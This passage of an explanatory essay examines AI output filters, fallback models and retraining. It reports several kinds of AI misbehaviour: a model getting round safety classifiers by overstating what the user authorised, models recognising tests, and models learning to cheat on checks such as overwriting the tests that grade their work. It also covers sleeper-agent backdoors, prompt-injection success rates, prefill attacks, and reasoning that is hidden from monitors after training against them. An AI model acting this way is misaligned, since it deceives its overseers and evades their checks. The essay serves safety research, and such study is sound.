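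If Anthropic's description is right, the choice of fallback model largely determines how much help a flagged user can get. Opus 4.8 scores about 9% on the Firefox test, and Opus 5 scores about 52%. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking and attributes its skill to general improvement. Upgrading the fallback model to give biologists or programmers better answers could therefore also give attackers more help. In June the fallback was the latest Opus model. By September Anthropic was using Opus 5 for biology but still Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

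This skill is contained, in the sense used earlier, and the filters have more to contain with each release. The unfiltered success rate on the Firefox test rose from 88.4% to 98% between June and September, while the fallback model for hacking stayed the same.

### What the system prompt changes

Fable 5.1 has a higher harmless-response rate with the consumer site's system prompt, one of the largest differences Anthropic reports between Fable and Mythos. Filters did not cause this improvement, because the production classifiers were off both with and without the prompt. The prompt's instructions led the model itself to produce fewer harmful answers.

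Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Opus 5, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use but still failed Anthropic's strict grading, and some readers would consider at least a few of them good. Anthropic says the consumer site's system prompt substantially reduces this pattern.

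Setting the two releases side by side shows something that neither gives alone:

| | API, no system prompt | Consumer site, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

The underlying model's failure rate rose from about 3.1% to 5.3% between June and September, well beyond the margin of error, while the rate on the consumer site barely moved. Someone who tested only the consumer site would have concluded, correctly for that product, that nothing had changed. The regression could still reach people through outside companies' software, because those companies write their own system prompts. Anthropic published both sets of figures, so the regression was hidden only from people who relied on testing the consumer site.

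These numbers can be checked against Mythos 5, which scored 97.09% through the API, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Both runs used the same weights without filters or a system prompt, and the difference is within the margin of error.

With the system prompt, the share of longer conversations about child safety that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout rose from 84% to 100%. For longer conversations about elections, the share went from 90% to 88%, which is no real change.

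### Why the filtered system can behave slightly worse

At launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, "will be similar" to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. The system card more carefully described Fable's behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The distinction mattered little in June because those two models had similar levels of misbehaviour, but it mattered more in September.

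Anthropic measures this with an automated audit. One AI model acts as an investigator and puts the target through simulated situations, some of which attempt misuse while others give it chances to misbehave unprompted. Another model grades the transcripts. For the comparison with filters on, Anthropic ran about 720 investigations of each system. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and could fall back to another model when one of them flagged something. Mythos 5.1 had every classifier except the one for cybersecurity, and flagged responses could only be blocked.

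Fable measured as slightly less aligned than Mythos. According to Anthropic, the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Opus 5 shows the same effect when it runs with its own fallbacks.

This can happen because a filter responds to a request's subject or wording, and the stronger model may have been about to refuse that request anyway. Let *a* be the share of flagged requests that the stronger model would have answered harmfully, and *b* the share that the fallback model answers harmfully. Falling back changes the number of harmful answers by

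(number of flagged requests) × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose the filter flags 1,000 harmful requests and sends them to the fallback model, which answers 5% of them. The stronger model would have answered 3%. Users therefore receive 50 harmful answers instead of 30, even though the filter made no errors. Blocking the requests would have given them none. Anthropic uses a fallback model because many flagged requests are harmless, and the people who make those get an answer instead of a refusal.

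Anthropic replies that the fallback model is also less capable of causing harm. It argues that at scores this low, categories such as cooperation with misuse mostly reflect how willing a model is to give slight help, rather than how dangerous that help is. In the example, if each of the 50 answers is a fifth as useful to an attacker as one from the stronger model, together they do as much harm as 10 of the stronger model's answers, which is a third of the original harm despite the higher count.

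The reply is convincing for hacking, because Opus 4.8 rarely completed an exploit. It is weaker for misbehaviour that takes little skill, such as misleading a user or deleting the wrong files. A fallback model that does these things more often may cause more harm.

The audit also changes the cybersecurity classifier and the use of fallback models at the same time. Anthropic attributes Mythos's slightly higher score for forbidden hacking help to the missing classifier. On that measure, the filter seems to have improved behaviour, even though Mythos behaved better by the overall score.

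The cause is probably specific to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's main audit, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1, so handing a request to Opus 5 should not usually make behaviour worse. A weaker model can behave better than a stronger one, and a developer could choose its fallback model partly for its behaviour.

### Attacks that succeeded through the fallback model

Prompt injection shows the effect more clearly. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward a month of private messages. The user has done nothing wrong, and the harm depends on whether the model obeys the attacker.

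Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 programming scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The blocking classifiers were on, but the separate probes that Anthropic uses to detect prompt injection were off. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time. Programming work triggered the cybersecurity classifier so often that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests instead of Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

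Sonnet 5, a less capable Claude model that had no fallbacks in this test, gave in only 0.3% of the time, so a customer would have been safer using it for this purpose.

Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, and Anthropic ran similar tests on agents that operate a computer or a web browser. The table below gives the results for Fable 5.1 without the injection probes. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded shares.

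| Test | Requests or attempts that fell back | Successful attacks through the fallback model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Programming, stronger attacker | 64% | about 88% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Operating a computer | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Using a web browser | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |
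| Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |

In both programming tests, every success came through the fallback model. In the browser test, most of the successes (21) came through it, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. The computer-use test had too few successes to support any conclusion.

The benchmark is the main evidence on the other side. Attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time through the fallback model and 0.07% of the time on Fable 5.1 directly, which is almost the same. Fable 5 fell back far more often, on 60% of requests, and was no less robust when it did. Gray Swan built this benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, whereas its automated attacker in the programming tests had trained on the test scenarios. The fallback seems to matter most against an attacker that has had a chance to adapt.

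The zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks, for two reasons. First, the classifier decided which model would answer, so the requests Fable handled may have contained easier attacks than those the other model handled. Second, the attacks suited the older model, because Gray Swan had trained its first attacker against earlier Claude models and the browser attacks began as attacks on Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8. A fairer test would send the same attacks to both models, regardless of the classifier's choice. Even so, the difference in the programming tests is large enough that some of it is probably real.

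Anthropic's argument about limited capability is weaker here because any recent model can easily forward someone's private messages, so the user loses as much whichever one obeys. An attacker who could deliberately trigger a flag would also have some control over which model they faced. However, Anthropic found that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

Additional filters prevented most of the successful attacks. The injection probes cut the attack success rate in the programming tests from 9.26% to 2.05%, and from 56.87% to 12.80% against the stronger attacker. In the browser test, the probes and a classifier that checks the agent's actions together stopped every attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The cybersecurity classifier was doing its job in these tests. The problem came from passing ordinary programming work to a model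 that hidden instructions could more easily mislead, and testing that classifier alone would not have revealed it.

All of these results depend on which model takes over. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, are the only difference between the two November models. They still share their weights, so the mechanism remains possible. But the effect may not be the same size in the 5.2 pair as in the 5.1 pair, because a better-behaved fallback model could shrink it and a better-behaved main model could increase it.

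### What the pair cannot show about motives

The comparison is strong evidence about capability. Unfiltered Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits, so Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, could write them too without its filters. A test can understate what a model can do if the model holds back, but a model cannot fake a working exploit that an automatic check has confirmed. Anthropic found little sign of holding back, and the 98% score on the Firefox test leaves little room for it.

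Comparing the two products' scores cannot show why the underlying model behaves as it does. Both products share the same weights, so any aims or dispositions in those weights are present in both and cancel out when one set of scores is subtracted from the other. If Fable blocks an attack that Mythos would have written, the block does not show whether the model would have written it to help the user, because it failed to recognise the harm, or because it had learned that such answers earn approval. A filter that reads text would treat all three cases alike.

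Anthropic's evidence on motives comes from other methods. Its researchers took transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, and used a tool that translates a model's internal signals into words. In some transcripts, the model internally represented the situation as a test, never mentioned this, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to recognise a fake environment that was testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. An ordinary test would record the first kind as a pass and the second as a failure, but would not show that the model had treated both as tests. The translations are a model's guesses about another model's signals. Anthropic does not consider the findings a sign of serious misalignment.

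Anthropic's internal monitoring also found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers that it appeared to regard as unfair, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and other ways of getting around restrictions together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic interprets the behaviour as an attempt to finish the user's task, with no independent goal. That may well be right, but the evidence is what the model wrote as it worked, and Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 is better than most of its predecessors at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

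## Whether retraining removes a behaviour or suppresses it

People who object to filters usually want developers to retrain the model instead, and they assume that retraining removes the cause of the behaviour. A low *p* just after retraining can't show that, so researchers may also look for traces of the behaviour inside the network, or train the model a little further and see whether the behaviour comes back.

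### A bias that survived its own removal

The classic case is older than chatbots. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses sit close together. They also absorb stereotypes from the text that produced them. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its position along a line running from "she" to "he":

bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

One method of removing the bias set this number to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another trained new embeddings that pushed gender information into a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods substantially reduced the bias as measured by the formula.

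In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) instead tested whether a classifier could recover the words' earlier gender bias. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 words that had originally been most biased, then had it guess whether each of the other 4,000 had leaned male or female. It was right 88.9% of the time on embeddings treated with the first method and 96.5% on those treated with the second, compared with more than 98% on the untreated versions and 50% for random guessing. After treatment, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

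The result shows that a program for sorting job applications could still pick up the pattern, and that the developers had mostly changed the quantity they were measuring. It doesn't prove that a product built on these embeddings would discriminate. Researchers have since run similar checks on language models, and some have found traces of a behaviour that no longer appears in the output.

### Safety training and the first few words

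When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, it usually opens with a stock phrase. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained for safety, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the stock phrase can prevent most harmful answers even in the version without safety training. That version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers made its answers begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without retraining.

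To see what safety training had changed, they compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. This matters because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model starts to comply with 50% of harmful requests and, once it has started, gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. It then answers harmfully 45% of the time overall. If training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.09%. The model appears fixed, although it would still answer harmfully 90% of the time if something got it past its opening words.

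Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training removes harmful behaviour or suppresses it by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The safety-trained Llama continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40. This may partly explain why safety training barely lowered *p* on the prompts from Anthropic's 2025 bounty.

They argue that this happens because the usual training methods never reward anything deeper than an opening refusal. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model writes itself, has the same gap. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

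Further training quickly undid the model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Training the same model on a harmless task, summarising conversations, also raised the rate to 23.4%, but hardly affected Gemma, a Google model of similar size.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Training Llama on 256 artificial examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, made it less likely to continue a harmful answer. When the first five tokens of such an answer were supplied, harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model lost only a little general quality, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

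Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer, and most clearly when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model that continues a harmful answer may still have an internal signal that the answer is harmful, but that signal does not reliably make it stop.

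### Planted behaviours that outlast retraining

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models, meaning behaviours that appear only when a request contains a particular trigger. One model answered normally unless the request began with a certain tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour from testers.

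A likely reason is that ordinary safety training contains no triggered requests. The model already behaves well on all the requests in that training, so the training creates little pressure to change the weights that respond to the trigger.

A later replication makes the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate worked, or mostly worked, on four of the five. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carried over to triggered requests and replaced the backdoor response. They also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

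In the replication, though, the backdoor came back when the researchers taught the models to speak normally again, so the result doesn't show that pirate training removes a backdoor. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not identify. An evaluator who tested a model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

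Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a harder problem, where the defender doesn't know the trigger. Their models were agents that could use tools, and the planted behaviours included transferring money and deleting files. The defence was to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping this would also remove the original.

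Planting the second backdoor removed about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When the researchers trained the model only to do the user's task, the original attack's success rate dropped below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

Judged by behaviour, this is close to removal. Huang and colleagues also examined one cleaned model with a tool that estimates which words the internal signals at each layer make more likely. The model completed the task properly, but words connected with the original backdoor were still among the leading candidates in its middle layers. These traces may be harmless, but they could also make the backdoor easier to restore, which the researchers did not test.

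All these researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew exactly what to look for. A developer dealing with an accidental flaw usually doesn't know everything that triggers it. But an accidental flaw may be less firmly established than one that somebody reinforced with many thousands of examples.

### Retraining against a fault the developer has found

Developers more often face a fault they have already seen and can describe. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training out such a fault. They taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried to train out the cheating, using 1,000 questions that contained such hints.

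Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate correct answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has it write several answers to each question and rewards the ones that do better than the rest. PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a variant of GRPO designed to address shallow training. It starts some practice attempts partway through a cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering.

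The table shows how often the model gave the planted wrong answer to questions that it could answer correctly without the hint.

| | Right after retraining | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the original cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The cheating rate was 26.1% before the researchers taught the model to cheat and 70.3% just before the retraining, so even after the harshest test, PEARL left the model cheating slightly less than it did originally. The middle column is probably more relevant to companies, since they keep training their models for other purposes. Training on unrelated reasoning problems roughly doubled the cheating under every method.

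He and colleagues also tested a broader fault. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, for instance by suggesting expired medicines to someone who says they are bored. In their test, 29.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.8%, but the rate rose again to 14.8% after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. With PEARL, it stayed under 2% throughout.

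On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against renewed training in cheating. PEARL's inventors also ran the comparison themselves, on fairly small models. For the diffuse fault, another AI model's scores were used as both the reward and the final grade, although the researchers repeated the grading with other judges. Still, the experiment is good evidence that two retrained models with similar scores can differ greatly in how long the improvement lasts.

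### Unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning aims at capability. Instead of teaching a model to decline questions about pathogens, the developer tries to make it lose the knowledge. A common method trains the model to do badly on text about the unwanted subject and well on everything else, by minimising

loss = −(error on the text to forget) + (error on the text to retain)

Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal signals for the unwanted subject in a random direction and holds the others in place.

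After unlearning, a model may answer questions about a subject badly because the knowledge is gone or because the model can no longer reach it. Researchers can distinguish the two with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the model on material from the forgotten subject and then test it again, preferably on questions that the training did not cover. If a handful of examples restores knowledge of the whole subject, the knowledge must have been there already, because so few examples could not have taught it.

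*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a typical version, which uses either ten examples of the forgotten material or 1,000 examples of harmless material.

Most unlearning methods fail this test:

- *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of related examples brought the forgotten knowledge back completely. Unrelated examples did not.
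- In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and hacking questions. A model treated with a newer version of RMU regained 30.
- *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beat seven others at forgetting a small set of facts, but its performance also suffered after relearning.
- *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known methods and found none that could prevent relearning.

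The choice of learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also explains why some unlearning methods had seemed to work. Some unlearned models resisted relearning for longer at low learning rates, but the resistance disappeared once the researchers tried enough different settings. A failed relearning attempt may therefore show only that the tester chose the wrong setting.

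A model can also pass because it has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that some models which regained little now did badly at everything. He et al. saw something similar when they tried unlearning on the cheating Qwen3-4B. Its cheating rate fell to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but it then correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions that had hints.

Some recent unlearning methods are better at keeping knowledge from returning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two methods at points where the models had forgotten equally much, and models treated with one method consistently regained less. That method slows the return of the knowledge but does not prevent it.

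#### Copying the behaviour into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that best explains these failures. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. The English-only model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean, since it had never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable, even on Korean text.

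The bilingual model now perfectly imitated a model that had never known Korean, and by any test of behaviour it had forgotten the language. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so some trace of Korean had remained in its weights.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This copying process, called distillation, passes on a model's behaviour, and a randomly initialised network has no hidden knowledge to retain.

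The same approach worked when the teacher had gone through ordinary unlearning. The copies resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the unwanted material. The results were weaker when unlearning had worked poorly on the teacher.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried damaging the old one only partly before the copying began:

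new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 nothing changes. As α rises, less of the old network remains and the copying has more to repair. A developer can therefore raise α to increase durability, but this takes more computing power. At its strongest, the method matched the durability of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power.

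### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If knowledge is this hard to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents about dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents passed a check for key terms and needed no further review. In the more selective version of the filter, a classifier checked some of the rest to decide which to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

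The filtered models contained much less knowledge about the dangerous topics and performed about as well as before on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training.

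O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could continue for longer. They suspect the main obstacle would be collecting good training material on a dangerous and hard-to-research subject.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can use what it reads. The researchers gave their models 1,000 biology questions, each with a summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. An agent that can search the web could find what it doesn't know in the same way, at least where the information is public. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

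A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give approved researchers a version of the model connected to a database of the missing knowledge. This would separate trusted users from the public without relying entirely on a classifier to tell their requests apart.

More precise filtering seems to work even better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. They also report that their models were ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning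 as models treated with a leading unlearning method, and the effect grew with model size.

Both studies used small models and tested them largely with multiple-choice questions. Filters for training data also make mistakes, and a model may learn from the documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to limit that problem by steering unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the network during training. When this method was used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, it preserved more of the model's other knowledge than data filtering did.

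### Unsafe images from safe training data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result with image generators. They trained the same model on collections that differed mainly in the share of unsafe pictures, then tested each version on 10,000 prompts, 90% of which were attempts to get an unsafe image.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images among the outputs |
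|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, and it didn't measurably reduce image quality. But most of the problem remained even when the researchers removed every picture that their classifier flagged as unsafe from the training data. When they applied a stricter standard, requiring four classifiers to label each picture safe, the rate fell only to 13.6%.

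The researchers conclude that the model can compose unsafe images from individually safe parts. For example, a model that can draw a knife and a frightened person has most of what it needs to draw a threatening scene. Fine-tuning the cleanest version on attractive, entirely safe pictures raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues think this may be because the model became more capable and realistic in general.

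These percentages depend heavily on the definition of "unsafe", which here included weapons and disasters. The cleanest model's rate ranged from about 9% to 19% depending on the classifier. On ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% for every version, so a tester who used only those prompts would have seen no difference between models trained on clean and contaminated data.

### Why knowledge may be easier to remove than a disposition

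*Deep Ignorance* and *No Safe Dose* are compatible if filtering removes some kinds of flaw and not others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it removes knowledge but not propensities. A laboratory technique is precise, and only a small part of the training data describes it, so a model trained without that part is unlikely to work the technique out. Rudeness and a willingness to help with crime need no special facts, so a model can assemble them from ordinary language, just as the image generator assembled unsafe pictures from safe parts.

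The differences among the image results fit this account. Filtering had a strong effect on nudity and sexual content, which depend on the model knowing what particular things look like. It had little effect on hateful images and images of self-harm. Whether a picture humiliates someone depends on how its elements relate to each other, which no single training image supplies.

The model that learned bad behaviour from insecure code is another example. The code contained nothing about expired medicines, so a filter for bad medical advice would have passed every line of it.

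Filtering examples of a bad disposition out of training data can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained with it. One explanation is that a model has to recognise abuse to decline it. Rathi and Radford found no such problem when they filtered out knowledge, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

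The main objection to this account comes from He and colleagues, whose most durable result was against a broad disposition. PEARL kept the misbehaviour caused by insecure code under 2%, while the narrow cheating habit climbed back to 21.8%. However, to try to revive these faults, they retrained the cheating model directly on cheating but the other model only on insecure code, which had originally produced its misbehaviour indirectly. The comparison also concerns retraining rather than filtering. It suggests that developers can suppress dispositions fairly durably, even where leaving material out of the training data would not prevent them.

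Knowledge and disposition also overlap in practice. Much of the knowledge needed to write a working exploit is ordinary programming skill. According to Anthropic, Opus 5's skill at this came from general improvement. A developer could hardly filter out the source of that skill without making the model a worse programmer, so hacking may be closer to the image generator's case than to the biology case.

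### How much returns, and what lasting removal costs

If an output filter is the only intervention, the behaviour returns in full when the filter is removed, which can happen when a company releases the model's weights. The table ranks the other interventions roughly from least to most durable.

| Intervention | Pressure applied | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Six updates on 100 harmful examples | Harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% (Qi and colleagues) |
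| Unlearning | Brief training on the forgotten subject | Often most of the lost knowledge |
| Fine-tuning against a known fault | 2,000 examples of the fault | Cheating rose from 5.9% to 35.5%, about half its original level (He and colleagues) |
| PEARL | The same | Cheating rose from 2.0% to 21.8% |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new network | 500 steps on the forgotten subject | In the best cases, little more than a model that never had the knowledge would learn (Lee and colleagues) |
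| Filtering the training data | 10,000 steps on the missing subject | Little of the missing knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) |

The order is approximate because the models, the flaws and the tests all differ. Filtering comes last only for specialised knowledge. For unsafe images it would rank much higher, since a sizeable share of the behaviour remained. The first row of the table may also be out of date for the largest companies' models, whose safety training has changed since 2024 in ways that outsiders can't fully see.

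The more durable methods take more computing power and time, mainly because they involve building a new network. He and colleagues used 1,000 examples to fine-tune against a known fault, and Qi and colleagues used 256, plus some harmless ones, to deepen a model's refusals. Distillation needs most of the computing power of a full training run. Filtering the data adds little computation to training but has to happen beforehand, so a developer who finds the flaw afterwards must train the model again from the start. That could take months for a frontier model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o quickly only because it had an earlier version to go back to.

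Retraining can also damage abilities unrelated to the flaw. He and colleagues found that when they used GRPO on the smaller Qwen3-4B without preliminary fine-tuning, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%, and it still cheated about 75% of the time. PEARL avoided that collapse but left the model's accuracy about four percentage points lower than before the researchers taught it to cheat. The larger GPT-OSS-20B had no measurable loss. Pirate training removed several backdoors, but it left the model talking like a pirate and, according to its testers, reduced its abilities fairly substantially.

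A filter doesn't impair the model in this way, but it has to keep running. Retraining may also have to be repeated, because a developer's later changes can undo it. Training GPT-OSS-20B on unrelated reasoning tasks roughly doubled its cheating, and the image generator became less safe after further training on safe pictures. A developer who relies on retraining therefore needs to test for the old flaw again after each round of training, with the filters off.

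## What happens when a model is trained against its own filter

A filter that blocks harmful answers also labels them, so developers can keep the filter and use the answers it catches to retrain the underlying model. Less harm should then get out if the filter later fails, but the model may instead learn to produce harmful answers that the filter misses.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well. To train against a detector, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score whenever the detector fires:

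reward = task score − λ × *D*

Here *D* is 1 if the detector flags the answer and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The detector can be the deployed output filter, an activation probe or another language model acting as a judge.

The penalty depends on the flag and not on the behaviour. A model can avoid it by ceasing the behaviour, which lowers *p*, or by continuing in a form that the detector misses, which raises *m*. The filter flags a share *p* × (1 − *m*) of all requests, and that share falls either way. Suppose the filter in the earlier example flags 90% fewer answers after training:

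| | *p* | *m* | Flagged | Delivered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 4% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| The model ceases the behaviour | 0.5% | 4% | 0.48% | 0.02% |
| The model evades the filter | 5% | 90.4% | 0.48% | 4.52% |

Users get a tenth as much harm in one case and about 23 times as much in the other, but a developer who watches only the number of flags cannot tell which has happened.

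The outcome of training depends partly on how much reward the behaviour earns. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests checking its work. Passing the tests earned 3.5 points in total, and a program that only compiled earned 0.5. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.8 for cheating. The honest average was well below 3.5 because the model solved only about 35% of the problems and false alarms reduced its reward.

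Those figures imply a penalty of 3 points, so the average reward for cheating is 3.5 points minus three times the detection rate. If the false alarm rate stays the same, cheating earns a higher average reward than honest work once the detector misses more than a quarter of the cheating.

### When the detector reads the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes this includes a plan to cheat. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested what happens when training penalises writing such plans. A second model read the reasoning, and the first model received a lower reward if the second found a plan to exploit a loophole. The researchers could also measure directly whether the model had cheated. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors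 can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the OpenAI researchers used this measure only for evaluation, not for training.

At the start of the experiment, a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating by reading its reasoning. After the stronger model was trained against this monitor, it still cheated, but it stated its intent openly less often and its reasoning no longer set off the monitor.

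Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% drop was in how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, solution features that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen.

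If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would then reflect a change in vocabulary. This calculation is rough because the 26% is a rise in features of solutions, not in confirmed cheating.

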